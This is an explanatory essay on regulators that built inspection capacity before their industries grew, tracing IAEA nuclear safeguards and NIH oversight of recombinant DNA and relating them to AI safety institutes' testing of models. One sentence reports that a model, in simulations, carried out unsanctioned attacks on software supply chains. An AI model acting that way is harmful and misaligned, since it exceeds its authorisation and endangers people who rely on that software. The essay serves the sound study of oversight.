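# Track record of regulators building inspection capacity ahead of the technology they inspect

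## What does it mean for a regulator to be ready before an industry is?

Governments send inspectors to check things that can hurt people, such as boilers, aircraft, laboratories and banks. In an old industry, people have done this job for decades, but in a new one nobody has the training, nobody has agreed what to measure, and the firms know far more about their product than any official does. A regulator that waits for the industry to mature may face hundreds of sites and have no one to send, while one that hires early pays for people who at first have little to inspect, and it may train them for the wrong hazard.

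Some governments had inspectors at work while an industry was still small, but in other cases the industry outgrew the people meant to oversee it. Scholars of regulation have long asked what explains the difference, and the question now also bears on artificial intelligence, which governments are hiring people to test.

### The four parts of inspection capacity

Inspection capacity means the people, methods, access and money that let an oversight body check for itself what a regulated firm or state is doing.

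A regulator needs staff who know enough to recognise a fault, such as an embryologist inspecting a fertility clinic. It also needs methods, which are repeatable procedures for turning observations into findings. One example is pumping water into a steamboat's boiler at more than its working pressure to see whether it holds. Nuclear safeguards, the international checks against diverting civilian nuclear material into bombs, rely on the material balance, in which inspectors compare what went into a plant with what came out and what is still there. Inspectors need access to sites, records, staff and products in practice as well as in law. An offshore drilling rig may be legally open to inspection but out of reach on a day when no helicopter is free. Money pays for the staff, methods and access, and it has to keep coming because trained inspectors who leave for better salaries take their training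 with them.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and makes a similar split. It separates an auditor's resources (staff, money, computing) from its competence and access, and adds independence from the inspected firm. It also divides every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public body can be strong at one step and absent from another. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

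Legal authority, the power given by law to demand information, enter premises, test products or impose penalties, is separate from inspection capacity. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, lists technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as distinct ingredients of control over a risky technology.

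Two invented agencies show the difference between legal authority and technical capacity. Suppose a country passes a law on home battery packs after a run of house fires. Its new Battery Office may enter any factory without notice, seize samples and fine the owner a tenth of turnover. It employs six lawyers but no chemist, and it has no laboratory, so its officers cannot judge the production lines they inspect or test the cells they seize. The country next door has no such law, but it has a national laboratory with thirty electrochemists, a bunker for setting cells on fire, a test protocol that manufacturers respect and a ten-year budget. Manufacturers send in their cells because a good result helps them sell. This is a voluntary agreement, in which a firm lets itself be inspected though no law requires it. The laboratory learns a great deal this way, but if the manufacturer with the worst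 cells stops sending them, the laboratory cannot compel it to continue.

The Battery Office has real counterparts. The Basel II rules on bank capital required internationally active banks to disclose their internal risk models, but according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), regulators lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became clear only in the 2008 financial crisis. Understaffing can also weaken a legal duty before anyone breaks it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing of new AI models by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the duty would bind them only when the centre had the staff and tools to finish on time.

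### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has, or will have, harmful effects and can change it to prevent them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, in Collingridge's words, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. By the time the consequences are plain, control is slow and expensive.

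Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded petrol or what cars would do to social life. Decades later the harms were well known, but cars and their use had become very hard to change. He called the first situation the prediction horn and the second the control horn. Control gets harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson adds that politics also makes control harder, because people with a stake in the technology gather around it and defend it.

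Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with his remedies. He had little faith in better forecasting. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at small cost. Inspectors help with discovery, because when nobody competent is looking at the technology in use, mistakes usually come to light through accidents.

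Croy identified a weakness in this advice. The ability to correct a technology costs money, and people who cannot predict its harms cannot know how much to spend on that ability either. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it. The objection applies fully to early hiring, since a regulator has to guess what its inspectors should be able to detect. However, Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that people can make reasonable predictions about them by degrees.

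Parson's review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation supports his view, at least for physical hazards. New machines often cause harm through heat, fumes or waste that chemists already know how to measure. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," Parson writes. Regulators had a much harder time when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, as with the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, or when the harm depended on how people chose to use a general-purpose tool. He also singles out technologies with no clear boundary, including artificial intelligence. An inspectorate that can borrow its methods from an older industry therefore starts with a large advantage.

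### The pacing problem, and why capacity can come first

While the dilemma is about knowledge, the pacing problem is about speed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance". Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts are slower still. Andrew Askland, introducing *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, gives the example of privacy law, whose drafters describe a technology as it exists at one moment. By the time the rule applies, practice has changed and the wording no longer covers it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that the two problems make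 each other worse, because policymakers who must act under uncertainty also act late.

Some people don't see it as a fault when regulation lags behind technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, and similar reasoning has shaped American law on commercial spaceflight. But that argument is about rules, and a government can build inspection capacity without writing rules.

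A rule has to state in advance what firms may and may not do, so its drafters need the knowledge that Collingridge thought they would lack. A regulator can hire a dozen engineers and give them a test rig with a much rougher idea of where the hazard lies. A wrong guess is also easier to correct, since a government can retrain an engineer, while a bad statute tends to stay in force. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. They argue for building capacity first because recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that begins once the risks are unmistakable will probably finish too late. The EU passed its law first. Its AI Act gives national authorities the task of running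 "sandboxes", supervised settings in which firms try out AI systems, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects those authorities to face a very steep learning curve.

The capacity-first argument has two difficulties. Bullock (2026) himself raises the first, which is that to a libertarian it looks like giving the government a tool and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. He concedes that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new powers. The second is access. A government can hire people, develop methods and set aside money on its own initiative, but to see inside a private company it needs either a law or the company's consent.

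AI safety institutes are an attempt to build this kind of readiness. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, though several now use other names and most cannot compel developers to cooperate. Britain created its institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Much of its work is testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and it says developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models had. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the aim is to understand such systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", in remarks carried by the news site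 DIGIT. This policy follows the argument for building capacity first, but it is being tried on an industry that was already growing fast. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, found that most of the experts it surveyed expect AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within the next decade. The closest evidence on whether they are right comes from earlier attempts to put inspectors in place ahead of an industry.

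### What counts as ahead, and what counts as success

A regulator is ahead of its industry if trained inspectors are at work before the industry begins to grow fast. If inspectors began visiting plants in 1970 and the number of plants began to rise rapidly in 1976, the regulator was six years ahead. Founding an agency or passing a law does not count as the start of readiness, since either can happen years before the first competent inspection. The start of fast growth is harder to date, because historians could place it a few years apart depending on whether they count plants, flights, devices or customers. A lead of one year therefore means little. A long lead can also make a regulator look better prepared than it was, because the industry may have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to oversight, or because oversight held it back.

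A regulator that prepares before its industry does is successful only if its inspectors find what they were meant to find and its oversight holds up as the industry grows.

The first test judges a body against its own purpose. Failure usually comes to light when an accident or a whistleblower exposes something that inspection should have caught. Undeclared activity is the hardest to catch, because a system built to check reports will miss what was never reported. An inspector enforcing the ban on chemical weapons may find a pesticide factory's paperwork in order while a nerve agent is being made in an undeclared building. A long run of clean inspections is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the firms may be behaving well or the inspectors may be looking in the wrong place.

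The second test is whether oversight holds as the industry grows. An aviation authority that knows every airline in the country has a harder job once any hobbyist can buy a drone. If the number of sites grows and the number of staff doesn't, inspectors visit less often or look less closely. The regulator may also delegate some of the checking to the firm's own staff or to auditors the firm pays. This can be a sensible way to grow, but oversight has stopped holding when the regulator can no longer tell whether the delegated checks are any good, or when it has slid into regulatory capture and serves the interests of the industry it oversees. A regulator whose thirty inspectors catch every bad weld in ten plants passes the first test, but it fails the second if it has the same thirty inspectors for four hundred plants a decade later.

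### Limits of the evidence

The cases are few, and people chose them for particular reasons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI, and also because they differ from one another. He concluded that none is a perfect analogue. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study of nine regimes does not measure whether auditing worked or establish causation. One inspectorate that was trained and working before its industry took off is enough to show that this can be done, but it provides very little evidence about how often such attempts succeed.

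Regulators' failures are also better documented than their successes. After a disaster, a commission of inquiry takes sworn testimony and writes a long report on what the inspectors missed, whereas twenty uneventful years produce only annual reports. Researchers therefore have less evidence about why inspection succeeded and have to infer the causes.

Some of those successes may be luck. In the 1970s, scientists paused early recombinant DNA experiments, which spliced genes from one organism into another, while experts assessed the danger. The research resumed under tighter laboratory rules and no catastrophe followed. Parson says this may have been responsible management or a lucky gamble. Even for nuclear power, which has a much longer operating record, he thinks a few decades might be too short a time to tell.

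No one can observe the same industry without its inspectors, so the usual substitute is to compare industries that got inspectors at different times. But those industries also differ in how dangerous they were, how many firms they had and how fast they grew, and with so few cases it is hard to separate the effect of timing from these other differences.

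## How did nuclear safeguards get inspectors before there was much to inspect?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear safeguards from Vienna and reports to the United Nations, created a safeguards division in 1958, nearly four years before its first reactor inspection. By 1986 it employed about 190 inspectors, who made 2,050 inspections that year. Yet in the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year and missed a weapons programme that was partly on the same site as the reactors they checked.

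### Five professionals and an empty list

The IAEA grew out of a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953. Since 1945 the United States had tried to keep nuclear technology secret, but the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. Grumm, a former head of IAEA safeguards, describes the new policy in *IAEA safeguards* (1987) as a move from denial to cooperation. Countries with the technology would share it for peaceful use, and recipients would let inspectors check that they had not put it to military use. Much of this history comes from former staff like Grumm, who are fairly frank about the early years.

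The IAEA's Statute, which came into force in July 1957, gave inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they needed to trace nuclear material, but only where a country had received help through the IAEA or had agreed to its checks. This power was strong on paper, but nobody had written procedures for using it. David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped negotiate the Statute and then joined the IAEA's staff, records in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that in mid-1958 the IAEA had no safeguards system and was applying safeguards nowhere.

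India proposed that the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that runs the IAEA, should not set up a safeguards division for the time being. Egypt, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union and its allies backed the proposal, but the Board rejected it by 17 votes to 6 in June 1958. A month later Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, became the division's first member and its director.

In 1959 the IAEA's safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, but no separate budget, no safeguards agreements and no inspectors. One of the five, the Argentine engineer Carlos Büchler, later became the first designated inspector. In the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), a volume of personal recollections, he calls the group "true amateurs" because only one of them had direct experience of accounting for nuclear material. At one staff meeting a senior colleague said that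 an implosion bomb could not work because metals do not compress, although American scientists had exploded one about fourteen years earlier.

With nothing to inspect, the staff drafted rules and gave out research contracts. Some of the research aimed to develop an instrument to measure the plutonium in used reactor fuel from a distance. In about 1960, a panel of experts expected such methods fairly soon. More than thirty years later, Büchler noted that the panel's optimism had been misplaced.

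Japan was the first customer, asking the IAEA to buy three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor. Canada wanted to test the safeguards provisions and offered the uranium for one dollar. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved safeguards written for that one reactor, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. Supporters of inspection took the length of the debate as proof that the IAEA needed standard rules. The Japanese government then asked for an exemption for the uranium, as its agreement allowed, so the safeguards division lost its first chance to practise inspection.

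The Board approved the first standard rules in January 1961. They covered reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts, which were then mostly research and experimental reactors. A companion document of June 1961 defined what inspectors could do much more cautiously than the Statute had. The IAEA had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. The host government could refuse a particular inspector, choose the airport and the route, and send its own officials along. Fischer thinks many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced laboratories.

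In February 1962 Büchler and his director made the first inspection, at a small research reactor in Norway called Nora. Norway had asked for an exemption because the reactor's power was below the 3-megawatt threshold, and the IAEA agreed on condition that its staff could first confirm the design. They confirmed it, the Board granted the exemption, and nobody inspected Nora under that agreement again.

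The more useful practice came from the United States, which opened four of its reactors in June 1962 for IAEA staff to train on. The US Atomic Energy Commission already had inspectors in the countries it supplied, and they taught the IAEA staff how to audit records, take inventory and account for material. Büchler considered this help essential, and wrote in 1997 that the IAEA still used improved versions of the methods worked out then. By the end of 1963 the division was responsible for 24 installations, up from none two years earlier.

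### Why countries let the inspectors in

Countries that sold reactors and fuel could make buyers accept inspection, which the IAEA could not do on its own. By the end of 1959 the United States had peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and every agreement required safeguards. American inspectors did the checking at first. In the 1960s the United States decided that the IAEA would do it under new and amended agreements, except those with Euratom, Western Europe's atomic energy community.

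According to Fischer, every partner of the United States except Japan objected strongly at first. They knew the American inspectors and got on with them, while an IAEA official might come from a hostile country. But many agreements were due for amendment and the partners still depended on American supplies, so they accepted. Japan put all its American-supplied plants and fuel under IAEA safeguards in September 1963, and Britain and Japan soon agreed to do the same for British supplies.

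India followed a similar course. It had fought the 1961 rules, but in 1963 it did not object when the Board agreed to extend them to larger reactors, of the kind Canada and the United States were selling to India. Fischer (2007) says that India and its supporters accepted inspection only once they understood that they could not get American civilian technology without it. Grumm adds that countries without nuclear weapons also wanted to reassure their neighbours and be reassured by them, a motive that became stronger later.

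The Soviet Union at first opposed safeguards, comparing them to a spider's web for trapping developing countries, and sided with India in the IAEA Board. In June 1963 it began to support them. Fischer suggests several reasons for the change, including the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis and regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but he thinks the main one was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry.

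The IAEA's access depended heavily on whether the supplier insisted on it, as Western Europe shows. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom and let it inspect its own member states. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General and a former US congressman, sent angry telegrams to Washington. The American representative on the IAEA's Board warned that without a compromise the agency might as well be "finished". But the State Department and Eisenhower cared more about European unity, and Euratom at least had a working safeguards system. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

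Access obtained through a sale also covered only what the supplier had sold. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used material outside IAEA safeguards. Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi at first ran on Canadian fuel, which was under safeguards before it left Canada, so inspectors knew exactly how much was going in. Then Pakistan learned to make its own fuel. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board, for the first time, that the IAEA could not verify that nobody was diverting fuel from two plants under its safeguards, the Karachi reactor and one in India. Pakistan replied that its agreement did not provide for the extra measures the IAEA wanted. The report drew attention, and both governments eventually accepted additional checks.

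### From single reactors to whole countries

In 1964 the Board removed the 100-megawatt limit. It adopted a fuller set of rules in 1965 and extended them in 1966 to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to fuel factories. The staff got early practice at these harder-to-inspect plants in August and September 1967, when ten inspectors took part in a trial at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. They followed ten tons of used fuel through the process and ended with less than 0.3% of the material unaccounted for.

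The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, gave the IAEA a much bigger job. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. The IAEA had already set up a second division for research, held its first training course for inspectors and rehearsed a complete negotiation with Finland. A committee open to all IAEA member states met in June 1970 and finished a model agreement by March 1971.

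The United States and the Soviet Union pressed the committee for wide access. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted less, because they worried about industrial espionage and because the treaty would not oblige their competitors in the countries with nuclear weapons to admit any inspectors. They won two limits. Inspectors would check only material in plants that the government had declared, and on routine visits they would go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. The model agreement provided for special inspections elsewhere, but only if the state consented or the Board decided that an inspection was urgent and essential.

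In *Nuclear Safeguards* (1969), Sharpe, who ran IAEA inspections in the Americas and Africa, estimated that the IAEA would need about 200 professional inspectors if all countries without nuclear weapons were under full treaty safeguards by 1973.

| Year | Safeguards staff | Budget | Under safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 5 professionals, no inspectors | None of its own | Nothing | Grumm |
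| 1964 | 11 professionals and managers | $330,000 | 36 reactors | Sharpe, Fischer |
| 1969 | 34 professionals and managers | $920,000 | 70 reactors | Sharpe |
| 1970 | 70, including 40 inspectors | $1.0 to 1.3 million | About 84 reactors and fuel plants, 78 minor locations | Grumm, Fischer |
| 1980 | 270, including 120 inspectors | $18 million | 410 facilities, 307 minor locations | Grumm |
| 1986 | About 440, including 190 inspectors | $38 million | 485 facilities, 414 minor locations | Grumm |

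The IAEA did not reach Sharpe's figure even by 1986. It had some extra time because the five Euratom countries without nuclear weapons did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan waited until 1976. All of them held out for special arrangements that gave their own inspection systems a role in the inspections. When they joined, the number of reactors and complicated fuel plants under safeguards rose sharply, and Grumm admits that for a while the IAEA could not recruit and train people fast enough. The number of facilities per inspector rose from about two in 1970 to more than three in 1980, while the plutonium under safeguards grew from about one tonne to eighty.

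The inspectorate had a head start of about thirteen years, counting from the Nora inspection to the Euratom ratifications, but it still fell behind when the big countries joined at the same time. It had partly caught up by 1986. Starting early gave it rules, trained people and a method that it could apply to each new country without renegotiating the basics.

### How an inspector checks a plant

The material balance works like a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors and the operator divide a plant into material balance areas, zones whose boundaries everything nuclear must cross at a point where someone can measure it. The operator keeps records of what crosses, and the government sends reports to Vienna. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count containers, weigh some of them, test others with radiation detectors and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. From time to time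 the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring everything in the area. The IAEA then calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and finds 345 kg at the end. By its records it should have 350 kg, so 5 kg is "material unaccounted for" (MUF). That might be theft, but plutonium also sticks to the insides of equipment, and every measurement has an error.

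Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A metal seal on a store shows whether anyone has opened it, and if nobody has, the inspector need not remeasure the contents. Automatic cameras watch places such as storage ponds. In 1986 the IAEA had more than 325 photographic and television systems running, and its staff checked over 10,000 used seals at headquarters.

The IAEA also had to decide how much missing material matters. The 1971 model agreement sets the aim of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but gives no numbers. An advisory group of technical experts supplied them in 1977. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

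How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

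Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, because competent designers need far less material. He also objects to the one-month goal, since shaping the metal takes only about a week, and argues that even a prompt alarm would leave diplomats too little time to act. Counting inventory more accurately would not solve that problem, and he concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold such material at all.

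### How much plutonium could go missing

Material accountancy works well for items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, but much less well in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder.

A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and takes one inventory a year, with a measurement error of 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kg (one standard deviation). Even if nobody steals anything, its material unaccounted for (MUF) will vary by about that much from year to year. An inspector who raised the alarm at 8 kg, one significant quantity, would therefore accuse honest operators almost every other year. To hold false alarms to 5%, the inspector has to set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A theft of exactly 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to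 exaggerate it. To be caught 95% of the time, a theft must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, which brings the total to 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg, nearly 33 significant quantities.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this argument in 1990. He used the design of Japan's Rokkasho plant and the IAEA's standard for measurement error, and calculated a figure of 246 kg. Lyman (2005) restated the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that it still held.

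More frequent inventories would help, because the formula uses only the plutonium handled between them. With monthly inventories at the 8,000 kg plant, the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. But operators would have to clear the equipment every month to measure what was in it, and a state that took 5 kg a month would usually stay under the monthly threshold of 11 kg.

According to Lyman, the IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet the 8 kg goal at large plants and adopted a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what its measurements could detect. The IAEA's revised criteria dropped the term in 1991. Some people thought this meant stricter standards, while Lyman suspects that the change hid an embarrassing number. This is a critic's account of the IAEA's position, since Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear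 industry.

In the IAEA's defence, its advisers offered the detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, never as requirements. The model agreement also combines accountancy with seals and surveillance, so a thief would have to get past the cameras as well as hide the loss in the books. This combination works well for drums in a sealed store, but less well for plutonium that the operator has to keep moving through pipes and workshops.

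Experience at real plants supports Miller. At a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai, plutonium dust collected inside the sealed work cabinets, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open and measure the dust directly, but the operator refused and the inspectors could not force it to comply. It gave in only after an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost about $100 million and brought the MUF below 10 kg in 1996.

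A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, which was under Euratom safeguards, is evidence of both the value and the limits of material accounting. Liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a pipe inside the plant, and several safety instruments that should have given a warning were not working properly. The operator's material accountants were the first to notice, but not until March 2005, eight months after the leak began.

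### Iraq, 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium between inspections. The IAEA rejected Israel's claim that safeguards would have missed this. Grumm still called the accusation unfounded in 1987. Fischer, writing after the Gulf War, agreed that inspectors would probably have caught that scheme, but accepted that Iraq had intended to build a bomb.

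Iraq's weapons programme did not depend on the reactor. After the country's defeat in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme, with important parts at Tuwaitha. The safeguarded reactors stood near the entrance, and a high earth bank hid much of the rest of the site. A defecting scientist revealed in early 1991 that Iraq was also working on an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium, which the Americans had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. The claim at first seemed incredible.

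The inspectors had mostly followed their rules. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, explains that until 1991 the IAEA saw its task as verifying the material that states had declared. A government that admitted inspectors was assumed to be acting in good faith. More staff would have meant more visits to the same two reactors. Fischer doubts that even much more curious inspectors would have learned much, since only someone flying low over Tuwaitha could have seen how much was going on there. Special inspections might have helped, but the IAEA would have needed a reason to make them, and member states disliked inspectors arriving without permission.

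The part of the system that did work also had a mistake in it. The IAEA decided how often to visit each reactor by the amount of material there, although a state in a hurry would use everything it had. According to reports that emerged in 1995, Iraq had planned during the war to seize its safeguarded French and Soviet uranium soon after an inspection and make a single bomb. Fischer considers the plan implausible for several reasons, but it showed that inspectors needed to consider a country's total stock.

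In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA a new mandate in Iraq. The agency's special team could go anywhere without notice, copy or remove records and take samples, and it had carried out 32 inspections by 1996. Iraq had accepted these terms after losing a war, so no other country was likely to agree to them.

### The Additional Protocol and its limits

The IAEA needed an agreement that ordinary countries would sign, and after about four years of work its Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A country that adopts it has to tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear industry, including uranium ore, related activities and future plans. Inspectors get access to more places and may use newer techniques. One of the most useful, which the IAEA introduced in the mid-1990s, is to wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. Enrichment plants almost always release a few particles,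 which show how enriched the uranium is.

The protocol applies only to countries that choose to bring it into force. In 2012, Roberts counted 115 of them out of 181 with safeguards agreements. In 2010, inspectors used the wider access 142 times, compared with 1,750 ordinary inspections.

The protocol has not removed the problem of undeclared activity. Cochran quotes an estimate by Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Such a plant releases very little that is detectable from outside. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards has conceded that the protocol does not guarantee that inspectors will find every secret site. Roberts found that the IAEA had detected only one of the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear work, the one in North Korea.

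The budget also became a constraint, because member states kept it from growing in real terms. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards increased fivefold between 1987 and 2010, but the number of days inspectors spent in the field stayed about the same.

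## Who checked the laboratories when gene splicing was new?

Nuclear safeguards had staff before there was anything to inspect. American genetic engineering had rules early on, but the agency that wrote them had only a handful of people to administer them and left most of the checking to the scientists and their employers.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from two different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

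### From a moratorium to the 1976 guidelines

In 1970 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, proposed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him, worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment, as Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997). By 1973 other researchers were splicing genes in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. Cook-Deegan knows of nobody who broke this voluntary pause.

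Berg's committee also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint advisers. On 7 October 1974, NIH set up what became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the possible danger. The RAC held its first meeting as the conference ended and spent the rest of the year turning this principle into detailed rules.

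NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing before he approved the guidelines, to the dismay of the RAC's chairman. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* (1979), Fredrickson admits that he could not have explained the difference between a guideline and a regulation when the job reached him. He issued them on 23 June 1976. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the version NIH published in July, set stricter conditions than the scientists at Asilomar had recommended.

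The NIH guidelines were based on guesses about the hazard. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the agency conceded that it had little experience to draw on and that its confidence rested on scientists' judgment. Most of these scientists were molecular biologists. The original Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had one expert on gut bacteria but none on epidemiology, infectious disease or plant disease. Fredrickson later thought that specialists in infection would have seen how unlikely the usual laboratory bacterium was to become an epidemic germ.

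### Matching an experiment to a laboratory

The NIH guidelines banned some types of experiment and assigned each permitted type two safety levels, one for the room and one for the organism. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes both scales in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was like any hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients' samples. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards so that germs would not drift out through the door. In P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind further barriers such as airlocks.

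Biological containment, an idea that came out of Asilomar, relied on organisms that could not live long outside the laboratory. Its levels ran from EK1 to EK3, and most experiments used K-12, a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. At EK1, researchers used ordinary K-12 with an approved carrier for the foreign gene, such as a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA). EK2 and EK3 required weakened bacteria that might, for example, die in sunlight or need a nutrient scarce in nature. Anyone who developed such a strain had to send NIH data on how well it survived.

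In early 1977, several competing laboratories wanted to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. The NIH guidelines allowed this, though they banned some other experiments, including the release of engineered organisms outdoors. The required precautions depended on where the gene came from. The drafters had asked for more caution as the source got closer to human beings, partly because animal cells may carry viruses that can infect people. A rat gene required P3 and EK2, which meant a laboratory with inward airflow, a weakened strain of bacteria and a plasmid that NIH had certified for use at EK2. A committee at the researcher's university and an office at NIH both had to review the plan before work began.

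Two researchers could look up the same experiment and get the same answer, but the method classified plans on paper. NIH relied on people at the university to tell it whether the work matched the plan.

### Six people and a thousand part-timers

NIH had no power to regulate, but if a scientist broke the guidelines, it could suspend or end the grant, or all its recombinant DNA grants at that institution. This gave NIH some leverage over work funded by others, because a university with NIH money for recombinant DNA had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects.

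The Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, which NIH created in 1976, answered questions, approved the membership of local committees and kept records. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) that NIH had six people working full time on the guidelines and spent about $500,000 on them in fiscal year 1980. More than 1,000 others across the country gave some of their time, mostly as members of local committees or as scientists following the rules.

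Every institution doing gene-splicing research had to have a biosafety committee of at least five people. The committee approved and periodically reviewed projects, adopted plans for spills, and reported serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. Members could not review their own projects, but they were mostly the researcher's colleagues. From December 1978, at least two members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community.

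Central review did add something to this delegated checking. One applicant to the RAC did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison. A member who knew the species pointed this out, and the application failed.

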